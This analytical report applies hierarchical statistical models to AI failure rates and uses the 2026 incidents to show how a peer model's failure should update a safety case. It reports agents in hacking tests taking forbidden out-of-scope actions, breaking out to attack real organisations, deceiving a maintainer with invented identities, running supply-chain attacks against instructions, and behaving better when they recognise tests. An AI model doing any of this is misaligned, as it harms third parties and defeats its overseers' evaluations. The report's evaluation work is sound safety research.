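The term aᵢ describes how failure-prone model i is in general, and τ is the standard deviation of aᵢ across models. The term bⱼ describes how hard prompt j is for all models, and dᵢⱼ is model i's particular weakness on prompt j. Models tend to fail on the same prompts if bⱼ varies widely and dᵢⱼ is small, whatever the value of τ.

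Overlap between models' failures matters when an owner relies on one model to catch another's failures, as it does with backup generators that share a cause of failure. If a model fails on 2% of prompts and its checker errs on 10%, undetected failures make up 0.2% of answers when the errors are independent, but 2% when the checker errs on every prompt where the first model fails.

Overlap also limits what an owner can learn from testing many models on one set of prompts. If the set is unusually hard, every model looks worse than it is. Suppose the choice of prompts typically shifts a model's measured log-odds of failure by 0.25. Averaging ten models reduces this error to about 0.08 if each model has its own prompts, but leaves it at 0.25 if they all share the same prompts and find the same ones hard.

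### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest of these comparisons concerns wrong answers to exam-style questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the answers on two public leaderboards and calculated how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
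|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third data set, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

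They then tested which features of a pair predict its agreement. On the HuggingFace data, a shared developer adds 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. Models of similar size also agree more. On Helm, a shared developer adds only 2.2 points, but accuracy has a large effect. The regression predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models. The features explain 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs on HuggingFace, 61% on Helm and 42% for the résumés, but this doesn't explain why the average pair agrees so often.

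Part of that agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it can't give the chance that a checker misses a failure.

Shared judgements between models could leave many more job applicants without an interview, according to a simulation by Kim and colleagues. In the simulation, each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job rather than rejected because of a shared error.

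### Similar models and answer letters

Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared failures from the way models write (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. The more patterns the answers share, the greater the reduction and the smaller the distance between the models. To remove similarities that come only from using the same characters, they repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes in random order and kept the part of the distance that this control did not explain.

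On ten other benchmarks, Tieman and Markou calculated how much more often the two models in each pair gave the same wrong answer than their error rates and the popularity of each wrong answer would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. After they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four.

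A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, so the measure is a weak guide for choosing a checker. The correlation also depends on the random-order control. Without that control, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models fails less often.

Some patterns that look like shared ignorance come from the test format. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, the questions that need it should form a group that each model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in the answers of 24 models to 500 questions, after allowing for each model's overall skill. The strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. The small model Llama-3.2-1B answered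 "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the answer options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter and not the question.

Removing Llama-3.2-1B lowered the pattern's strength from 49.9 to 35.0, within the range that one general skill could produce. Removing any other single model left it above 47. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model answered it correctly with the options in all four positions, which makes lucky guesses very rare. The remaining evidence of structure was marginal (p = 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the test). It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models. Later analysis traced it mainly to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

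This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' findings, because they compared which wrong answer the models chose, while Ali recorded only whether each answer was right. Ali's test could also miss real gaps in knowledge, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time.

If five of ten peers are near-duplicate versions of one base model, a hierarchical update that treats them as independent draws from the population will make the population look more uniform than it is and the estimate of its average too certain. The owner should put them in a linked subgroup, as with generators from one factory.

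Nearly all this evidence concerns exam questions, so it does not show whether models that make the same mistakes in chemistry also tend to help with the same harmful requests or break the same rules when they act as agents.

### What existing hierarchical models pool

Several groups use hierarchical models to evaluate AI, but mostly to pool results within one AI model. An owner who wants to learn from other AI models' failures needs to pool results across AI models.

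*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It uses the logit-normal model and variants of it. One example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in coding and reasoning, treating the two domains as draws from a shared distribution. Another adds GPT-4o and pools across the two models, their domains and four benchmarks. A third covers four models on 165 agent tasks.

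The example with two models gives the between-model spread, τ, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. Under this prior, τ has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2, and even at 0.2, 95% of models would have odds of success within a factor of 1.5 of the median. That is far too narrow for an owner who wants to predict an untested model. The first example uses the same prior for the spread between domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.78 on the log-odds scale. The spread estimated from these two scores alone is about 1.3, but with this prior the most probable value is about 0.35. The prior barely affects the estimates for the tested domains, which rest on thousands of questions, but it would make a prediction for a new domain much too confident.

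The two-model example also ignores shared difficulty. It gives each model its own domain effects, so evidence that GPT-4o fails more often on coding does not raise the estimate of Claude's failure rate on coding. The agent example uses task and difficulty-level terms that are shared across models, and a wider prior, with a scale of 0.5, for differences between models.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up using the same software, compares hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. On agent tasks, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples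 whole groups and is the best-known alternative for grouped data. These results support pooling in general but provide little evidence about how well it predicts results for a model with no record.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as report AI 800-3. The report uses generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the logit-normal model, to estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to the results. The analysis covers 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, according to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. Such a data set could also yield a τ for error rates.

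In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) pool over related subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++, within one model. They treat broad domains, such as law and coding, as independent. They use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of results. They also weight each type of task by how often users request it. If a model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 5% of legal tasks, its overall failure probability is 1.8% for a user whose tasks are 80% coding and 20% legal, and 4.2% for a user with the reverse mix. The method assumes every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not suit agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

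In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give every prompt its own independent beta prior, with no pooling. They then test next whichever prompt should reduce uncertainty most. On two sets of agent tasks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading the tests evenly. They mention that Hsu and Shekhar (2026) do use earlier models' results to evaluate a new one.

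| Method | What it pools over |
|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, one model | Domains |
| Luettgau and colleagues, two models | Models, domains and benchmarks |
| Luettgau and colleagues, agent tasks | Models, tasks and difficulty levels |
| Keller and colleagues | Questions |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Subdomains within a domain of one model |
| Kher and colleagues | Nothing |

### A spread estimated from four models

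Estimating τ for AI failures requires testing several models on the same prompts under the same conditions. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) did this on a small scale, running about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark three times each on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Three of the models failed on roughly 7% to 11% of responses and the fourth on 31.9%. The average over all four was 14.4%, which implies that the middle of the three lower rates was about 8%.

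The standard deviation of the four log-odds is 0.83, and chance accounts for little of it. Failures were concentrated on a few prompts, some of which produced failures in all three responses, so three responses to one prompt give little more information than one. Treating the data as 225 independent trials per model and subtracting the variance expected from chance gives a τ of about 0.8. This is close to the 0.86 for German generator transformers and well above the median of 0.28 for treatment effects in medical reviews.

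Almost all of this spread comes from one model. Without it, the standard deviation is about 0.25, and chance could produce nearly that much among three identical models. Combining the four results with the half-normal prior of scale 1.0 suggested earlier for failure probabilities gives a median τ of about 0.9 and a 90% credible interval from 0.5 to 1.7. If τ is 0.5, 95% of models have odds of failure within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and if τ is 1.7, that factor rises to 28.

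The estimate has other weaknesses. Broadwater counted harmful answers, failures to refuse and incoherent text together, and the spread for any one of these could be larger or smaller. The models also range from GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, to small, cheap ones. An owner comparing their model only with recent models trained in similar ways might expect a smaller spread, though these data can't be used to estimate how much smaller. For now, the results from the four models are not a good reason to abandon the scale of 1.0.

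### How prompts and test settings add to the spread

If evaluators test each model in a different way, differences between the tests look like differences between the models. Broadwater measured one such effect by varying a single model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at a temperature of 0 to 7.6% at 1. If two laboratories tested copies of this model, one at each temperature, their results would suggest a spread of about 0.24 between the copies.

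Prompt wording can have a similar effect. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students tested AI models with prompts they wrote themselves. Three groups of students gave GPT-4.1 mini largely the same competition mathematics problems without asking it to reason step by step, and its most common answer was wrong in 68%, 64% and 76% of cases. Treating the groups as three different models would give a spread of about 0.3. Some of this spread is due to chance, and wording may not explain all the rest, because Ding could not recover which versions of the model the students had used.

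Definitions of failure matter as much for AI models as for generators. Broadwater reports that failure probabilities rose as he took more samples of each prompt. Taking more samples should not raise the average share of responses that fail, but it will raise the share of prompts with at least one failure. If a prompt produces a failure 2% of the time, the probability of at least one failure is 6% in three attempts and 87% in 100. An analyst who mixes records based on these two definitions will greatly overestimate τ.

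Automated grading can make models look more similar than they are. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects some of their correct answers. Both errors move the measured failure rates closer together. A judge can also favour models from its own developer, which lowers their measured failure rates.

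If differences in testing are unrelated to the models, their variance adds to the estimate of τ². With a true τ of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 from test settings, the apparent spread is √(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.58. To avoid this, evaluators can give every model the same prompts at the same settings and have people check a sample of the automated grades. An analyst working only from published results can add a term for each laboratory or setting, if some models appear under more than one.

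An analyst who adds terms for individual prompts must also convert the resulting τ before using it for overall failure rates. If prompt difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale and models fail about half the time, a spread of 1.0 between models on a given prompt corresponds to a spread of only about 0.65 in their overall log-odds of failure.

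## Updating on an unchanged AI model after a peer fails

An owner can verify that an AI model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same as last month, but the system may still have changed. Its behavior also depends on the tools the owner grants the model, the requests of a changing set of users, and safeguards such as classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests or actions). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications also depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner's test record may then describe a model that is no longer in use.

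In the update below, a model counts as unchanged if its weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and type of work are the same as in its tests. If any of these has changed, the old test runs should count for less. Safeguards alone can determine whether a peer's failure is relevant. For example, in 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that ran without the usual filters. Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

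None of the evaluation methods in the last section uses one model's failure to revise the estimated failure probability of another model already in use. Hsu and Shekhar's method, which Kher and colleagues cite, comes closest but is meant for new models. The calculation here adapts the formula for generators, so it is a worked example, not an established procedure.

### What the AI Security Institute measured in 2026

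The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can hack into simulated networks. Three of its 2026 analyses also counted how often the agents did something the test did not allow:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating analysis, published in July | Any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach the goal | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
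| Live incident, 25 to 28 July | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
| Simulation, published in September | A completed supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software others use) | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 0% |

The cheating rates come from The Decoder, which reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its rates as lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may miss some attempts.

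AISI's *Incident Report* reports failures in ten runs during the live incident, one of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. The September figures appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which does not give the number of runs.

The between-system spread τ depends heavily on the type of failure. For cheating, subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves a τ of about 0.23. For supply-chain attacks, the gap between Astra and Sol alone implies a τ of about 1.3, and including GPT-5.5's zero would raise it further. An owner who estimated τ from minor rule-breaking would therefore pool the systems' data far too much when estimating the risk of a serious attack.

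### The update from start to finish

Suppose the target model has had no failures in 500 test runs, and its owner has promised that it fails in at most 1 run in 200 (0.5%). The peer, Mythos 5, failed in 9 of 43 runs. Before hearing about the peer, the owner expected a typical model to fail in 1% of such runs, with σ = 1.5, and so was 90% sure that the typical rate lay between 0.09% and 11%.

On the log-odds scale, the owner's expectation is −4.60 and the peer's record is −1.33, with a squared standard error of 1/9 + 1/34, or 0.14. If τ is 1, the formula for one peer moves the target's estimate by 2.25/(2.25 + 1 + 0.14), or 66%, of the gap of 3.27. Before the target's own record is included, its median estimate rises from 1% to 8% and the variance of its log-odds falls from 3.25 to 1.76. To include that record, the owner multiplies this distribution by (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, the probability of 500 clean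 runs, and integrates numerically.

The 500 runs may deserve less weight because the model may recognise some of them as tests. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use, a clean run has a probability of 1 − 0.2p. The 500 runs then provide about as much evidence as 100 runs that the model could not recognise. The lower half of the table uses this reduced weight.

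| Own record counts as | τ | Failure probability, before and after | Chance that it exceeds 0.5%, before and after | New clean runs to restore the earlier chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 runs | 0.5 | 0.17%, 0.99% | 4.4%, 93% | 1,800 |
| 500 runs | 1 | 0.15%, 0.38% | 3.4%, 25% | 540 |
| 500 runs | 2 | 0.10%, 0.14% | 1.8%, 3.3% | 115 |
| 100 runs | 0.5 | 0.50%, 3.0% | 34%, 99.9% | 1,300 |
| 100 runs | 1 | 0.45%, 1.3% | 30%, 81% | 350 |
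| 100 runs | 2 | 0.33%, 0.48% | 21%, 32% | 70 |

With the record at full weight, the same news makes a breach of the limit almost certain at τ = 0.5 and barely changes its probability at τ = 2. But the two records are also evidence about τ. If τ were only 0.5, it would be very surprising for one model to fail in a fifth of its runs and another in none of 500. Both records together are about 35 times as probable at τ = 2 as at τ = 1, and tens of thousands of times as probable as at τ = 0.5. If the owner averages the first three rows, weighting each by this evidence and by the half-normal prior with scale 1.0, the probability of a breach rises from 3.7% to 5.8%.

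That fairly mild result assumes the two models faced comparable tests. If the peer's test was much harder, the difference between their records is weak evidence of how much the models differ, so the owner can't use it to dismiss the rows with a smaller τ.

The peer was also the worst of the seven models in AISI's test, so relying on its record alone overstates the problem. Including the other six models at τ = 1, with the 44 clean runs split evenly among five of them, lowers the chance of exceeding the limit from 25% to about 19%. The peer's nine failures were also not independent. AISI traced most of the unsanctioned actions to one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. If we allow for this by counting the record as 2 failures in 10 runs instead of 9 in 43, the share of the gap passed on falls from 66% to 58%.

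### What the new runs should test

The owner needs fewer new clean runs in the lower half of the table because the owner was less confident to begin with. These numbers hold only if the model cannot tell the new runs from real use. If the model also recognises four in five of the new runs as tests, the owner needs five times as many.

The best new runs recreate the situation in which the peer failed. Anthropic simulated the task in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in roughly 30%. An owner of either newer model learns more from that test than from any calculation based on Mythos 5's record.

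Replaying a single incident can also show whether its outcome was typical. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic then reran the model from points in that transcript, and the model kept attacking in most cases. Relying on the original run alone would have overstated how reliably the model stops when it should.

Such tests can be expensive. In AISI's hardest published simulation, a median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, 540 runs would cost about $91,000 to $232,000. Shorter tasks would be cheaper, but they may end before the model reaches the point where the peer failed.

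### Separating the model from the test environment

A peer may fail because of how it behaves or because of where someone tested it. The model for failure counts can include both:

log-odds that model i fails in environment e = μ + aᵢ + cₑ

Here aᵢ has a standard deviation of τ across models, and cₑ has a standard deviation of ω across test environments. The share of the peer's gap that reaches the target depends on whether the two share an environment:

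different environments: σ²/(σ² + τ² + ω² + s²)

same environment: (σ² + ω²)/(σ² + τ² + ω² + s²)

With τ = 1 and ω = 1.5, the share is 40% if the environments differ and 80% if they are the same, compared with 66% in the model without an environment effect. For a target tested in a different environment, adding ω has the same effect as raising τ from 1 to √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8, so the results are close to those for τ = 2.

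The incidents of mid-2026 are evidence of an environment effect. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations in tests with one contractor, Irregular. The companies blamed a misconfiguration. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access when they did. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the three companies' cases in a single entry, and an analyst should likewise count them as closer to one event than three.

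But the environment cannot explain everything. Mythos 5 failed in the partner's test and again in AISI's, where the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access, and it performed worst in Anthropic's simulations. Failing in such different settings suggests that the model itself is unusually prone to this behaviour. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

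Mythos 5's results also allow a rough estimate of ω. Its failure rate was 21% in AISI's test and about 80% in Anthropic's simulation. That is a gap of 2.7 on the log-odds scale, which implies an ω of about 1.9. This estimate is probably too high because the two tests counted different actions, but it suggests that 1.5 is not extreme.

Separate effects for model and environment may still be too simple. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. No single ranking of the two models fits both results, so the formula would need another term for how a particular model behaves in a particular environment. Part of Astra's attack rate may come from such an interaction.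 Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission to attack, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

### A retrospective test on the incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quoted the head of Anthropic's frontier red team telling his staff to "remember this moment as the first true AI safety incident." Anthropic's own models had entered real systems months earlier without anyone noticing.

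OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, and four of the six hit the same organisation (Willison, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company after an evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model internet access.

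An analyst working on 23 July could easily have counted Anthropic's 141,006 runs as failure-free. With a flat prior, that record would have given 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 47,000. The search then found a rate of 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the probability of no failures in 141,006 runs is only 0.25%. The analyst would have been wrong to count unexamined runs as successes and should have treated them as missing data.

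A simpler model uses only whether each developer has had such an incident. An analyst who expected about 10% of developers to be affected, with a Beta(1, 9) prior, would have raised the chance for another developer to 18% after OpenAI's case and put the chance that both Anthropic and Meta were affected at 4.5%. A flat prior would have given 67% and 50%. One affected developer is far too little evidence to choose between these priors, so the model could not have supported a firm prediction in July.

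Knowing about the shared contractor would have helped more. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the contractor's environment was open to the internet. Suppose a developer's models had a 90% chance of entering a real system at some point if it was open, and a 2% chance if it was closed. Before any incident is reported, each developer using the contractor has a 10.8% chance of one. Once Anthropic reports an incident there, Meta's chance rises to 75%. These probabilities are illustrative, but in any such model the news raises the estimate mainly for developers who share the contractor.

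The cheating rates published on 21 July average 11%, which predicts about 13 failing runs among the 122 in the AISI test that went wrong that week. The actual number was ten, but this agreement is mostly luck, because the cheating analysis counted much milder actions. The prediction also fails for individual models. Five models had no failures in 44 combined runs, which would happen only 0.6% of the time at a rate of 11%. A statistical model fitted in July would have given good reason to expect agents to leave the scope of their tests, but not to expect one to invent identities to deceive a real software maintainer.

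### Objections and replies

There may be too few developers for a useful estimate. Only a handful of companies train leading models, and models from one company share data and methods. The owner can group each company's models in a linked subgroup, but with three or four companies the prior will largely determine the estimated spread between companies. Models from one company are also not necessarily alike. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's hardened simulation, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and attributes much of the behaviour to details of training. An owner therefore needs to know how a peer was trained, but companies rarely publish that in enough detail.

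The evidence on exposure is even weaker. Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with serious incidents, or 1 in 69 million. In AISI's test, the rate was 10 in 122, or 1 in 12. Most of the 481 million runs probably had no hacking task and no internet connection, so they could not have failed in this way. The rate should be calculated from the number of hacking runs with live internet access. Until developers publish that number, an owner can use the incidents as a reason to investigate, much as drug regulators use spontaneous reports, but should take failure probabilities from tests with known run counts.

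Even those tests differ from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The agents also had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet, which OpenAI notes as a possible contributing cause. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The table's figures therefore need adjusting before they are applied to a model that answers customers' questions. They are more relevant to an agent given a difficult goal, network access and hours of unsupervised time.

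Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and it is not obvious which way this distorts the results. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its record looks too good, which is why the calculation includes a reduced weight. But a model may also act harmfully because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their 30% could overstate the risk in real use. Mythos 5's behaviour is less reassuring, because when Anthropic edited its transcript to make the environment look more real, it kept attacking until the evidence that it was real was unambiguous. More runs of the same kind will not settle this, since the model may recognise those too.

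The remaining objection is that the results can look more precise than they are. The method puts the chance of exceeding the limit anywhere from 3.3% to 99.9%, depending on the assumptions, so it can't certify that a model is safe. The owner should publish the whole table, because a single figure would hide how much the result depends on τ and on the weight of the model's own record. The table is still useful for deciding what to do next, because the peer's failure raises the estimate in every row and the owner can use the number of new runs to plan a test of whether the concern is justified.

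### Retesting and revising the safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI need continual updating because developers discover new abilities and failures after training. They propose linking each safety case's claims to current measurements. A peer's failure rate could be one of those measurements.

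Suppose the owner claims in the safety case, with 95% confidence, that the target model fails in at most 0.5% of runs. With the target's own record at full weight, this claim was justified at all three values of τ before the peer failed, but only at τ = 2 afterwards. If the target's record counts as 100 runs, the claim was never justified, and the owner should have revised the safety case before any peer failed.

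The owner can write the response into the safety case in advance:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A peer fails in a way the target could | Search the target's existing logs for the same behaviour |
| The claim no longer holds at some plausible τ | Test the target in the peer's situation, with the number of runs fixed beforehand |
| The target fails in a new run, or the tests will take too long | Revise the claim, and restrict tools or add safeguards in the meantime |

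Searching the logs is justified even when the probability of finding a problem is small, as Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure shows. Retesting takes more work, but it can reveal a problem that the old record missed. At τ = 1, a single failure in the 540 new runs would leave about a 10% chance that the target's failure probability exceeds the limit, instead of the 3.4% the owner hoped to restore, so the owner could not claim 95% confidence.

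A written trigger also helps prevent old judgements from going unreviewed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." After the incident, it began adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. An owner who makes similar changes no longer has an unchanged system. The old test record still counts, but the owner must then explain in the safety case why the new controls make the system no worse than the one tested.
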